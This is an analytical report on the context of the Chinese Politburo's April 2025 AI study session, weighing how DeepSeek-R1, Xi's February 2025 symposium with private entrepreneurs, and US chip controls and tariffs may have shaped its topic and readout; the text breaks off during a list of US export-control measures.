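# The context of the Chinese Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI: DeepSeek, private firms, chip controls and tariffs

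## The study session of 25 April 2025 and how such sessions are prepared

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party held a study session on artificial intelligence (AI). The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, is near the top of the Party and therefore of the Chinese state. Its study sessions (集体学习, literally "collective study") are recurring meetings on a single topic, usually with an expert's lecture and a closing speech by Xi. This was the second session on AI, after one on 31 October 2018.

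In the months before the session, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, Xi met private entrepreneurs in February, Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, and the United States and China put tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods. Analysts soon interpreted the session in light of these events. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments by specialists, called the timing important because the session came a few months after DeepSeek's rise. But an event that helps explain why the Politburo studied AI may not help explain why it met on that day or why the official summary took the tone it did.

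### From topic to lecture

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the sessions in December 2002. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes a two-hour format, with about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary. The discussion stays private. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary, called the readout, with the topic, the lecturer and selected remarks by the general secretary, and outsiders rarely learn more.

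The Center for Strategic Translation notes that the choice of a study session's topic also signals priorities to Party officials across the country. For example, when two Chinese regulators issued guidance on blockchain in June 2021, they cited Xi's speech at an October 2019 study session (Hart 2021, *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*). Gore thinks that under Xi the sessions have drifted from real learning towards "policy signalling or political charade". If so, the wording of a readout deserves close attention as a message, but it is poor evidence of what Politburo members learned or argued about.

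Politburo members can propose study session topics from their own policy areas, and the Party's General Office and other central bodies can also submit topics. Zhengzhou Evening News' *政治局集体学习揭秘* (2010), a report that draws on interviews with lecturers, similarly describes General Office staff choosing from pressing current issues and sending their choice up for approval. It is less certain who makes the final decision. Gore presumes that the general secretary does, and Hart thinks Xi probably has a veto.

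The Central Policy Research Office, the leadership's in-house policy staff, then works with the relevant ministries to find a lecturer, and presumably vets the text. According to Chiculture's *Collective Learning at the Political Bureau*, a dedicated group helps the lecturer prepare, and the lecturer gives three trial lectures over three months. The newsletter ChinaTalk also mentions up to three rehearsals, and cites a professor who needed more than three months to prepare a 2013 lecture on historical materialism.

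Whether DeepSeek could have put AI on the agenda depends heavily on that three-month figure, which other lecturers' accounts only partly support. Qin Yaqing of China Foreign Affairs University recalled four months of preparation and several mock seminars before a 45-minute lecture in February 2004. Zhao Shukai, a researcher at a government think tank, got a phone call in the summer of 2006 and spoke four months later. Both roughly fit the 2013 account. But Zhou Hong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences heard from a ministry in November 2007 and lectured in May 2009, about eighteen months later. The constitutional scholar Zhou Yezhong had only 15 days to prepare for the first session, on 26 December 2002.

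Those 15 days are a weaker precedent than they look, because there was no routine yet, the subject was Zhou Yezhong's own field, and the other lecturer, Xu Chongde, had helped draft two of China's constitutions. The SARS session of 28 April 2003 is a better example of speed. The epidemiologist Zeng Guang told Cai, in *非典十年反思*, a 2013 retrospective, that officials had arranged the session long in advance, with two lecturers on the history of science, and added SARS at short notice. Zeng spoke last, and every question afterwards was about SARS. So the Party can react within weeks, perhaps days. But the session of April 2025 had one topic and one lecturer, and it looks like officials planned it as a whole rather than adding a topic to an existing session.

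This sample is tiny, and most of it predates Xi. Lecturers also count from the day they were called, but by Gore's account officials start looking for a lecturer only once they have a topic, so preparation takes somewhat longer than lecturers remember. Three to four months seems the best guess for a session of this kind, which would mean officials chose AI as the topic between late December 2024 and late January 2025. They could have chosen it in February or early March if they hurried. If they chose it in April, they would have had to prepare as hastily as in 2002 or 2003.

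### An ordinary date

The date of the April session fits the pattern of the sessions around it. *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the running list kept by People's Daily Online, the Party newspaper's website, shows five sessions in 2025, all in the last week of a month: 28 February (on public security), 25 April, 30 June (on discipline among officials), 29 September and 28 November. The following spring's session was on 28 April 2026.

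The session's date is easier to explain than its topic or tone, because study sessions are tied to the Politburo's regular meetings. These take place roughly once a month, and Hart found that study sessions usually fall on the same day or the day after. *High Politics in China* (2026), the Takshashila Institution's review of the Politburo's year, lists four dates in 2025 with both a regular meeting and a study session, including 25 April, when the regular meeting dealt with the economy. The Politburo also met on 31 March, 30 July and 29 August without holding a study session, so the eight-week gap before the AI session was not unusual. Linking the date to the tariffs, for example, would require evidence that officials moved the session, and the calendar provides none.

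### The readout and its translations

The readout has eight paragraphs. The first summarizes Xi's message in one sentence. As AI advances rapidly, China should draw on the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the Party's term for concentrating state and market resources on key technologies. It should also hold to self-reliance (自立自强), focus on applications, and steer AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The second paragraph names the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and mentions "work recommendations" without giving any.

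In the third paragraph, Xi says that AI is a strategic technology and that China's overall strength in it has made a leap, but that weaknesses remain in basic theory and key core technologies. To address them, he calls in the fourth for more basic research, a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software, and an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) base of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. He also wants AI to change how scientists do research.

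In the fifth paragraph, Xi lists China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many settings for applying AI, and a huge market. He says companies should lead joint innovation with universities and research institutes, and the state should coordinate the construction of computing infrastructure. The sixth paragraph covers support: intellectual property, taxes, government procurement, access to facilities, finance, AI education at every stage of schooling, and better careers for researchers.

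The seventh paragraph is solely about risk. Xi says AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asks for faster work on laws and ethical rules and for a system of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the last paragraph, he describes AI as a potential "international public good", promises to help the Global South (broadly, the developing countries) build technological capacity, and calls for a worldwide governance framework. The readout does not name any company, AI model or foreign government.

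English translations of the speech differ. The best-known version, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, lacks the speech's most candid line, a sentence on weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The sentence is in the Chinese text, both in the CCTV version that the newsletter Sinocism reproduced and in the Xinhua version beside the English in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*. Its absence affects the tone, because in CSET's version Xi's demand to face the gaps comes straight after praise for China's progress.

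Two contributors to the DigiChina forum quote Xi as calling AI a "global public good" in the last paragraph, but the Chinese word is "international" (国际), as ChinaTalk points out. One of the two, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the phrase was borrowed from a 2024 statement by international AI safety experts. However, Xi is offering the world the benefits of AI, whereas the experts had safety in mind. Some influence is still plausible, but the wording is weaker evidence for it than Singer suggests.

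### The lecturer

Zheng Nanning is an engineer who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, and he has been president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, he co-founded China's first AI research institute in 1986 and started a national competition for self-driving vehicles.

Helen Toner of CSET took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the technologies then booming, such as large language models. This counts against the idea that a DeepSeek language model prompted the session, but does not refute it, because the organisers want somebody eminent and politically reliable, and such people tend to have made their names in an earlier period of AI. ChinaTalk noticed that both of the experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI have been vocal about its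 dangers. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword, and Gao Wen of Peking University, the lecturer in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task.

### What changed after 2018

The session of 31 October 2018 is the natural baseline for the tone of the 2025 session. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full 2018 readout. The official topic changed from the state and trends of AI development in 2018 to "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI in 2025.

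| | Theme | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | AI's importance | A strategic technology in a new industrial revolution | The same |
| Repeated | China's strengths | Vast data and a huge market | The same, plus a complete industrial system |
| Repeated | Safety formula | "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | The same words |
| Sharpened | Core technologies | Keep them firmly in China's own hands | Names high-end chips and foundational software |
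| Sharpened | Companies | Foster leading AI enterprises | Companies lead joint innovation |
| Sharpened | Policy support | Officials should increase it | A list of tools, from taxes to procurement |
| New | Prominence of applications | Demand-led development, in the body of the text | In the headline and the first paragraph |
| New | Risk | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented" risks; early warning and emergency response |
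| New | Foreign relations | Global competition only | A full paragraph on cooperation and the Global South |

In 2018 Xi spoke at length about AI in medicine, care for the elderly, smart cities and public security, but he said little about them in 2025.

Self-reliance in core technology is the theme easiest to over-interpret. It was already prominent in 2018, in a passage that urged scientists into the "no man's land" at the frontier and called for China to gain the initiative in global competition. The 2025 readout was more specific about chips and software. Toner's overall impression was of continuity, and the new readout does not mention generative AI, language models or AI agents, although the technology had changed enormously since 2018.

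The language on risk is a bigger departure. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety is rare in a document of this rank. They also noted that China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and its revised national emergency plan of February 2025 refer to mechanisms similar to those in the paragraph, and that the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024. The phrase was new from Xi, but officials had been working on the idea for years, so it need not have been a response to any event of early 2025.

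### Three questions for each event

The same reasoning can sort the other events of early 2025. For each of them there are three things to ask:

1. Did it come early enough to affect the choice of topic? With three to four months of preparation, late January is the likely limit and early March a generous one.
2. Does it show in the wording? With no company or foreign government named, any trace will be indirect, such as the sentence on high-end chips.
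3. Would the wording have been likely without it? A phrase that Xi had already used in 2018 cannot owe its existence to something that happened in 2025, though a sharper version of the phrase might.

A shock in April probably came too late to make AI the session's topic, because lecturers need months to prepare, but it could still have changed what Xi said about AI. His staff could presumably revise the closing speech until the last day, and Xinhua released the readout only on 26 April, the day after the session.

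## DeepSeek-R1 and the choice of AI as the topic

DeepSeek released two important models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, at about the time officials probably chose the session's topic. Several analysts credited the company with putting AI on the Politburo's agenda.

### The two models

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded the Hangzhou company DeepSeek in July 2023. Its V3 is a large language model, a system trained on a huge body of writing to generate text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download their trained parameters and run them.

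R1 is V3's base model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, R1-Zero, trained purely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers. A program checked them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against test cases. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. Without being given examples of good reasoning, the model began to write longer answers and to check and revise its own work. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

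R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, rewarded it for keeping to one language, and added training on writing and general questions.

In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1", the American reasoning model whose full version had come out the month before. The supplement to the later journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares the two using OpenAI's own scores for o1, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

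| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

So DeepSeek's claim was fair for mathematics and most coding, but R1 trailed in science and was much worse at recalling facts.

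DeepSeek's reported costs were very low, but they are easy to misread because they cover only the computing for successful runs. The V3 report gives $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek published no figure for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed the revised paper. The supplement gives $294,000 at the same assumed rent, more than two thirds of it for R1-Zero. This covers only the training added on top of V3 and excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, which includes nothing for staff or failed attempts.

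On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the American leaders in AI, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Newer systems have long since overtaken R1, and as of December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese but trail the strongest American models by some months.

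### Liang Wenfeng and the premier

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January. That afternoon, Liang met Premier Li Qiang at a symposium Li chaired to collect comments on the draft of the annual Government Work Report. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* translates the state broadcaster's account, which lists Liang among nine speakers, along with bankers, robotics experts and a champion gymnast. Liang was the only guest from a language-model company, and such invitations are rare. A year later, Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium* described the head of MiniMax as the second guest from an AI company.

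Li's staff presumably invited Liang before R1 came out, so at least part of the government had noticed DeepSeek because of V3 or its earlier work. This makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek influenced the choice of topic, since official interest began early enough for normal preparation, but it also makes R1 itself less important. However, the symposium was a government event, and Party bodies under Xi choose study topics. Liang's presence shows that people near the top were interested, but the session's planners may not have been among them.

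### The preparation-time argument

ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek "the obvious answer" to why the Politburo studied AI when it did. With the dates filled in, its argument goes like this:

1. A study session lecture takes about three months to prepare.
2. R1 came out 95 days before the session.
3. So R1 probably prompted the session.

ChinaTalk says only that the dates fit if officials began organising the session in January, and it credits DeepSeek's releases of late 2024 as well as R1.

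The first premise is about right on average, but lecturers' accounts of the lead time range from 15 days to 18 months. The topic of the April session could therefore have been chosen at almost any time since late 2023, and R1's release is one of many events that could have prompted the choice.

The second premise is correct, but R1 did not become a worldwide sensation on the day it came out. Nvidia's shares fell 88 days before the session, and China's Spring Festival holiday began the next day. If the sensation prompted officials to choose AI, they probably did so in February, which would have left about eleven weeks to prepare. That is feasible, but most lecturers remember having more time. V3 fits the usual schedule better.

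The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because AI was already high on the policy agenda. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* dates the government's AI Plus initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy, to the 2024 Government Work Report. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a mid-2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, instead date its announcement to the Party's economic conference in December 2024. Either way, the initiative came before R1, so officials choosing a topic that winter did not need DeepSeek to think of AI. ChinaTalk also suggests that the session may have been held partly to explain several new funding programmes.

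Still, AI had been a priority since at least 2017, and the Politburo went six and a half years without a second session on it. That long-standing priority can't explain why the second session came in 2025. DeepSeek is the most specific explanation for the timing.

### A slow response to ChatGPT

ChinaTalk also offers another explanation, based on timing that it says may be a coincidence. The 2025 session was held about two and a half years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2018 session was held about the same length of time after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. On this view, the Party leadership takes that long to digest a shock in AI, and the session would have happened without DeepSeek.

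The article dates the AlphaGo match to November 2016, but it took place in March of that year. The error weakens ChinaTalk's argument, because a November match would make the first lag only 23 months. With the correct date, the two lags are much closer, at about 31 and 29 months.

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the order of events differed between them. The 2018 session followed a 2017 national AI development plan, and ChinaTalk presumes that the session served to clarify how officials should carry out that plan. In 2025, the main policy document came four months after the session. The two explanations are also compatible, since ChatGPT could have made AI a likely topic sooner or later and DeepSeek could have determined when it was chosen.

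### What analysts made of the readout

Three days after the session, Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) stated that DeepSeek's success had pushed AI to the top of China's technology agenda. That may well be true, but Trivium gave no evidence that DeepSeek's success determined the session's topic. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, wrote only that the session "could" reflect greater interest after DeepSeek. It noted that on 29 April Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre that focuses strongly on large models. The visit is better evidence of interest in language models than anything in the readout.

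Helen Toner observed in the DigiChina forum that the readout repeated old themes and did not mention language models. These points and her comments on the choice of lecturer suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may not have prompted the choice of AI as the topic. Concordia AI adds that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, has rarely discussed large models in public.

But Toner concedes that the silence may be meant for outsiders, and notes that Beijing was busy regulating generative AI at the time. ChinaTalk also suggests that the passage on AI as an international public good may reflect R1, since developers in a country like Indonesia can download the model and build on it. Xi did not mention open-source models, so this is a guess. Toner's evidence mostly shows that officials planned a session on AI in general, but DeepSeek's success could still have given them the idea.

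### Confidence, the economy and control

DeepSeek may also have affected the readout's tone. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels technologically strong, and loosens control when it feels behind and needs growth.

Their clearest evidence is the contrast between two periods. From 2020 to late 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy rebounded strongly from the pandemic, Beijing fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and imposed strict rules on recommendation algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022. In April 2023, regulators drafted rules that required AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, but softened them by July after scholars and companies objected.

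R1 restored Beijing's confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that the two factors have conflicted, with confidence favoring tighter control of AI and the weak economy favoring looser control. They make no firm prediction about the result. But their own history suggests an earlier conflict. Between 2017 and early 2020 the economy grew by about 6.5% a year, yet Beijing regulated AI lightly because it thought China was still catching up. If confidence outweighed growth in those years, R1 should have led to tighter control.

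The safety paragraph seems at first to fit a link between R1 and the choice of topic. Three months after R1's release, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks and asked for faster lawmaking. Regulators had already adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March. In the DigiChina forum, Singer expected new regulation soon.

This reading has two problems. First, control in the 2020 to 2022 crackdown was mainly over information and ideology, whereas the safety paragraph is about monitoring, early warning and emergencies. Second, the Central Committee had already called for AI safety supervision in July 2024, when, according to Singer and Sheehan, Beijing was still relaxing its control.

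Other influences explain the wording at least as well. ChinaTalk found similar language in documents circulated at a summit in Paris in early 2025 by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that represents China in international safety discussions. One of the documents proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophes. In an essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal ten days before the session, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin described AI's development as "explosive" and called for better risk assessment.

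The theory is also hard to test against this readout, because confidence could explain the warnings and the weak economy could explain the promises of tax breaks and procurement. A better test would be whether binding rules become stricter. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou doubted that the speech would speed up such rules much, since the agencies that write China's AI standards already had detailed work plans.

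### Trivium's forecast and the AI Plus policy

Trivium predicted that central and local government would offer a wave of support, and that local officials would waste money on favoured companies. The first prediction was largely right. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed AI Plus policy, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Weeks earlier, Singer and Sheehan had described AI Plus as "more like a policy meme" than a plan with clear responsibilities for each ministry.

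But since AI Plus is older than R1, DeepSeek can at most have sped it up or made it more ambitious. There is some reason to think it did, because capable free models make it much cheaper for a province or a hospital to adopt AI, and Singer and Sheehan report that state-owned companies and local governments rushed to use DeepSeek's models.

The prediction of waste is harder to check. Liaoning province set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, and local governments elsewhere took on AI projects despite heavy debts, partly to impress their superiors. Private investors were more cautious. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Trivium's warning could come true in these conditions, but they do not show how much of the money was wasted.

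## Xi Jinping's February 2025 symposium with private entrepreneurs

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Xi gave a speech at a symposium on private enterprises in Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended, having previously met with other Chinese leaders. No analyst appears to have argued that the symposium caused the Politburo's AI session 67 days later, but a connection is worth checking because Liang was there and Xi called in April for companies to lead innovation.

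### The guests and the speakers

Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo's inner Standing Committee, chaired the symposium, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. The official readout, which Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025) gives in Chinese and English, names six speakers:

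- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips
- Wang Chuanfu of the electric carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of New Hope, an agricultural group
- Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars

The readout names no other entrepreneur, but the Japanese research institute RIETI counted 31 guests. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Chinese commentators studied the television footage and drew seating charts. SinoInsider's *Analyzing Xi's private enterprise symposium* counts fourteen executives seated directly opposite Xi and the other leaders. They included Liang, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent and Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL. None of these four spoke, though Liang had spoken at the premier's symposium in January.

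### What Xi promised and asked for

Xi's main message was that the Party's basic policies on private business "cannot and will not change". He described companies' difficulties as local, temporary and solvable. He promised fairer competition, easier access to finance, and action on unpaid bills and on arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. He added that the state would still punish companies that broke the law, whoever owned them.

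In return, he asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic, obey the law, stick to their core businesses and do more of their own innovation. He also said those who had grown rich should help others to prosper. The readout mentions technological innovation but not AI.

Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* reports that, on the same day as the symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases on protecting companies' reputations, and the legislature's leaders scheduled another review of a draft law on promoting the private economy. The symposium was evidently part of a campaign to reassure private business. That campaign had begun before R1's release, since the draft law had its first review at the end of 2024.

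### The crackdown and the guest list

Private companies needed reassurance after a regulatory crackdown. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, and Jack Ma largely withdrew from public view. Over the next two years, Beijing fined Alibaba, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after its American listing, and devastated the private tutoring industry. By early 2025, consumer spending was recovering slowly and property was in a slump. RIETI thinks the symposium was partly meant to make entrepreneurs more willing to invest. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* reports that private investment outside property grew 6% in 2024, so property probably accounted for much of the weakness in investment.

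Jack Ma therefore attracted the most attention of any guest. Gordon reports that analysts called the symposium a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, although officials had in practice stopped their campaign years earlier. The symposium confirmed a policy change that was already two years old by the chronology in Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper, so it is less likely to have started a new course that led to the AI session.

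RIETI classes five of the six speakers' companies as "hard tech", meaning fields such as chips, batteries and robotics, and notes that no property developer was invited. Zhang Jun, chief economist at China Galaxy Securities, told Yicai that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of the guests than at Xi's symposium in November 2018.

The clearest difference from 2018 is in the speakers. Most of the ten who spoke then came from small and medium-sized companies, according to CGTN's *China's private firms encouraged by strong signal of support* (2018). But Yicai Global's *Private Tech Firms Call on China to Support Industry* reported at the time that the audience already included Pony Ma, Lei Jun, Robin Li of Baidu and the founder of SenseTime. SenseTime, a facial recognition company, was one of China's best-known AI start-ups. Liang's invitation had a precedent, and may mean only that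 Xi's staff invite whichever AI founder is prominent at the time.

Observers also disagreed about how seriously to take the promises. Larry Hu, chief China economist at the bank Macquarie, thought Beijing was becoming more pro-business because a new trade war was approaching. SinoInsider, which is strongly critical of the Party, expected little to change. One reason it gave was that local governments are short of money and so have little incentive to stop extracting it from companies.

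### The first since 2018 or the third in all?

Yicai called the symposium the first of its kind since 2018, whereas Geopolitechs and SinoInsider also count a meeting on 21 July 2020. Both counts are defensible, because the 2020 meeting was not only for private companies. In his *Speech at a Meeting with Entrepreneurs* (published in 2025), Xi welcomed leaders of state-owned, private and foreign companies, companies from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and representatives of the self-employed. The 2020 meeting was about how businesses could survive the pandemic.

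| | 1 November 2018 | 21 July 2020 | 17 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | Private entrepreneurs | Businesses of every ownership type | Private entrepreneurs |
| Speakers | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Chair | Xi | Xi | Wang Huning |
| Economic background | Slowing growth, first tariff war | Pandemic; output down 1.6% in half a year | Weak demand, property slump, new tariffs |
| Politburo session on AI | The day before | None that year | 67 days later |

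The 2020 meeting is also a reason to be cautious about the promises of 2025. Xi told his guests that the state would protect the property and autonomy of all companies equally, but less than four months later regulators stopped Ant's listing.

### How the symposium might be connected to the AI session

The evidence for a connection between the two meetings is Liang's presence at the symposium and a phrase in the April readout. Singer and Sheehan list both meetings among Beijing's responses to DeepSeek's success. They say that leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, citing news coverage of the symposium, and promised better AI laws, citing the April session. On this account, DeepSeek influenced both meetings, and one need not have led to the other. But DeepSeek explains Liang's invitation better than it explains the symposium, since he was one of 31 guests at a meeting about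 the private economy.

The symposium could still have influenced the choice of topic directly. Geopolitechs' list of officials includes at least seven Politburo members, counting Xi, so nearly a third of the body heard the entrepreneurs. But if a speaker had persuaded them to study AI, officials would have had less than ten weeks to arrange the session, which is feasible but short. There is no evidence that any speaker suggested the topic. Commentators in the DigiChina forum, ChinaTalk and the newsletter Sinocism all discussed the April session without mentioning the symposium.

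In CSET's translation of the April readout, Xi calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises". The phrase fits the mood of the February symposium, but the Chinese word for enterprises (企业) includes state-owned ones. Xi had also already told business leaders in July 2020 to be pioneers of innovation and to invest more in research, so he could easily have used the phrase in April without having met the entrepreneurs in February.

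In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, independent researcher Kristy Loke describes the new whole-nation system as a balance in which the state provides strong organisation and resources but accepts that it is the market that can deliver breakthroughs in core technology. Because Xi reaffirmed this system in April, Loke concludes that DeepSeek's success did not change strategy, and she expects the government's role in AI to be "pivotal but measured". If Loke is right, Xi's attention to private companies at the February symposium and his emphasis on them in April both follow from a policy that predates DeepSeek.

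Loke's description fits the readout's passage on applications better than its call for a concentrated effort on chips and basic software. So the market has a large role in Xi's plan, but the state keeps much of the work on core technology.

The choice of lecturer is also weak evidence against a link with the symposium. The Politburo could have invited a founder if it wanted to learn from private companies, but it heard Zheng Nanning, a professor. However, academics usually give these lectures, and ChinaTalk reports that under Xi a growing number of lecturers have come from inside the Party and government, so an entrepreneur would have been a surprising choice.

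### Controls on DeepSeek's staff and investors

Within weeks of the symposium, The Information reported that DeepSeek executives had restricted some researchers' travel abroad, and that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Singer and Sheehan cite other reports that some employees had handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets, and that the authorities had told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek.

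The screening of investors is better evidence of state control than the travel limits, because it is less certain who imposed the limits. The Information's sources attributed them to executives, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities were responsible.

These controls suggest that Beijing is not simply leaving AI to the market, though a government can let a private company do the research and still guard the results. They are a stronger sign of official interest in DeepSeek than a seat at a symposium, because turning investors away means giving up investment. But provincial authorities did the screening, not the central Party bodies that plan study sessions.

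Later events point towards both more private money and more control. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed a $7 billion first funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The investors included a national AI fund as well as Tencent and CATL, whose heads had sat in the same row as Liang at the symposium. DeepSeek suspended a second round in July. Meanwhile, the travel curbs spread to other private AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

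### The 2018 precedent

In 2018 the Politburo's first study session on AI and Xi's symposium on private enterprises were a day apart, according to *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018* (Gitter, Bowie and Callan, 2018). On 31 October the Politburo held its regular meeting, which was on the economy, and noted growing "downward pressure" on the economy and "profound changes" abroad. It then held the AI session. On 1 November Xi chaired the symposium and spoke to Donald Trump by phone about trade.

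The promises were also similar to those Xi made in 2018. Newsgd's *Xi stresses unswerving support for development of private enterprises* (2018) lists six measures: lower taxes and fees, easier financing, fair competition, better implementation of policy, cleaner relations between officials and business, and protection for entrepreneurs and their property. Apart from the tax cuts, nearly all of them appeared again in some form in 2025.

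The pairing suggests that Xi turns to both advanced technology and private companies when growth slows and relations with Washington are tense. It does not suggest that a symposium leads to an AI session, because in 2018 the session came first. The events also had different backgrounds, as the AI session followed the 2017 national AI plan and Xi held the symposium amid fears that the state was squeezing out private business. Xi had already written an encouraging letter to entrepreneurs on 20 October, and Wanxiang (2018), a manufacturer whose president spoke at the symposium, reported that Xi had personally proposed the meeting.

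Two cases are too few to separate the possible causes, because a weak economy, a trade dispute and an existing AI policy were present both times. The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, so any symposium will fall near one, and only the shared topic of AI needs explaining. The July 2020 meeting is a counterexample, because Xi met business leaders during a severe downturn and warned them of rising protectionism, but the Politburo held no AI session that year.

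The trade disputes were also at different stages. In the week of the 2018 meetings, Trump said talks with China were "moving along nicely" (Meyer, 2018, *Trump Talks Up China Deal, But Xi Shows No Signs Of Caving*). Shortly before the February 2025 symposium, he added a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods, far less than the rate in force by the April session.

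## US chip controls and tariffs

The US had already restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years when Donald Trump imposed his first new tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025. By the day of the study session, his new tariffs totalled 145%, and Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20, its best AI chip still available in China. Several analysts interpreted Xi's speech as a response to this pressure. Their case is stronger for chips than for tariffs, because the readout mentions only the former.

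### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, tightened the rules in stages:

- On 7 October 2022, BIS announced licence requirements for selling China advanced AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it would presume to refuse licences for advanced factories owned by Chinese companies.
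- On 2 December 2024, it added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, a blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American technology. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.
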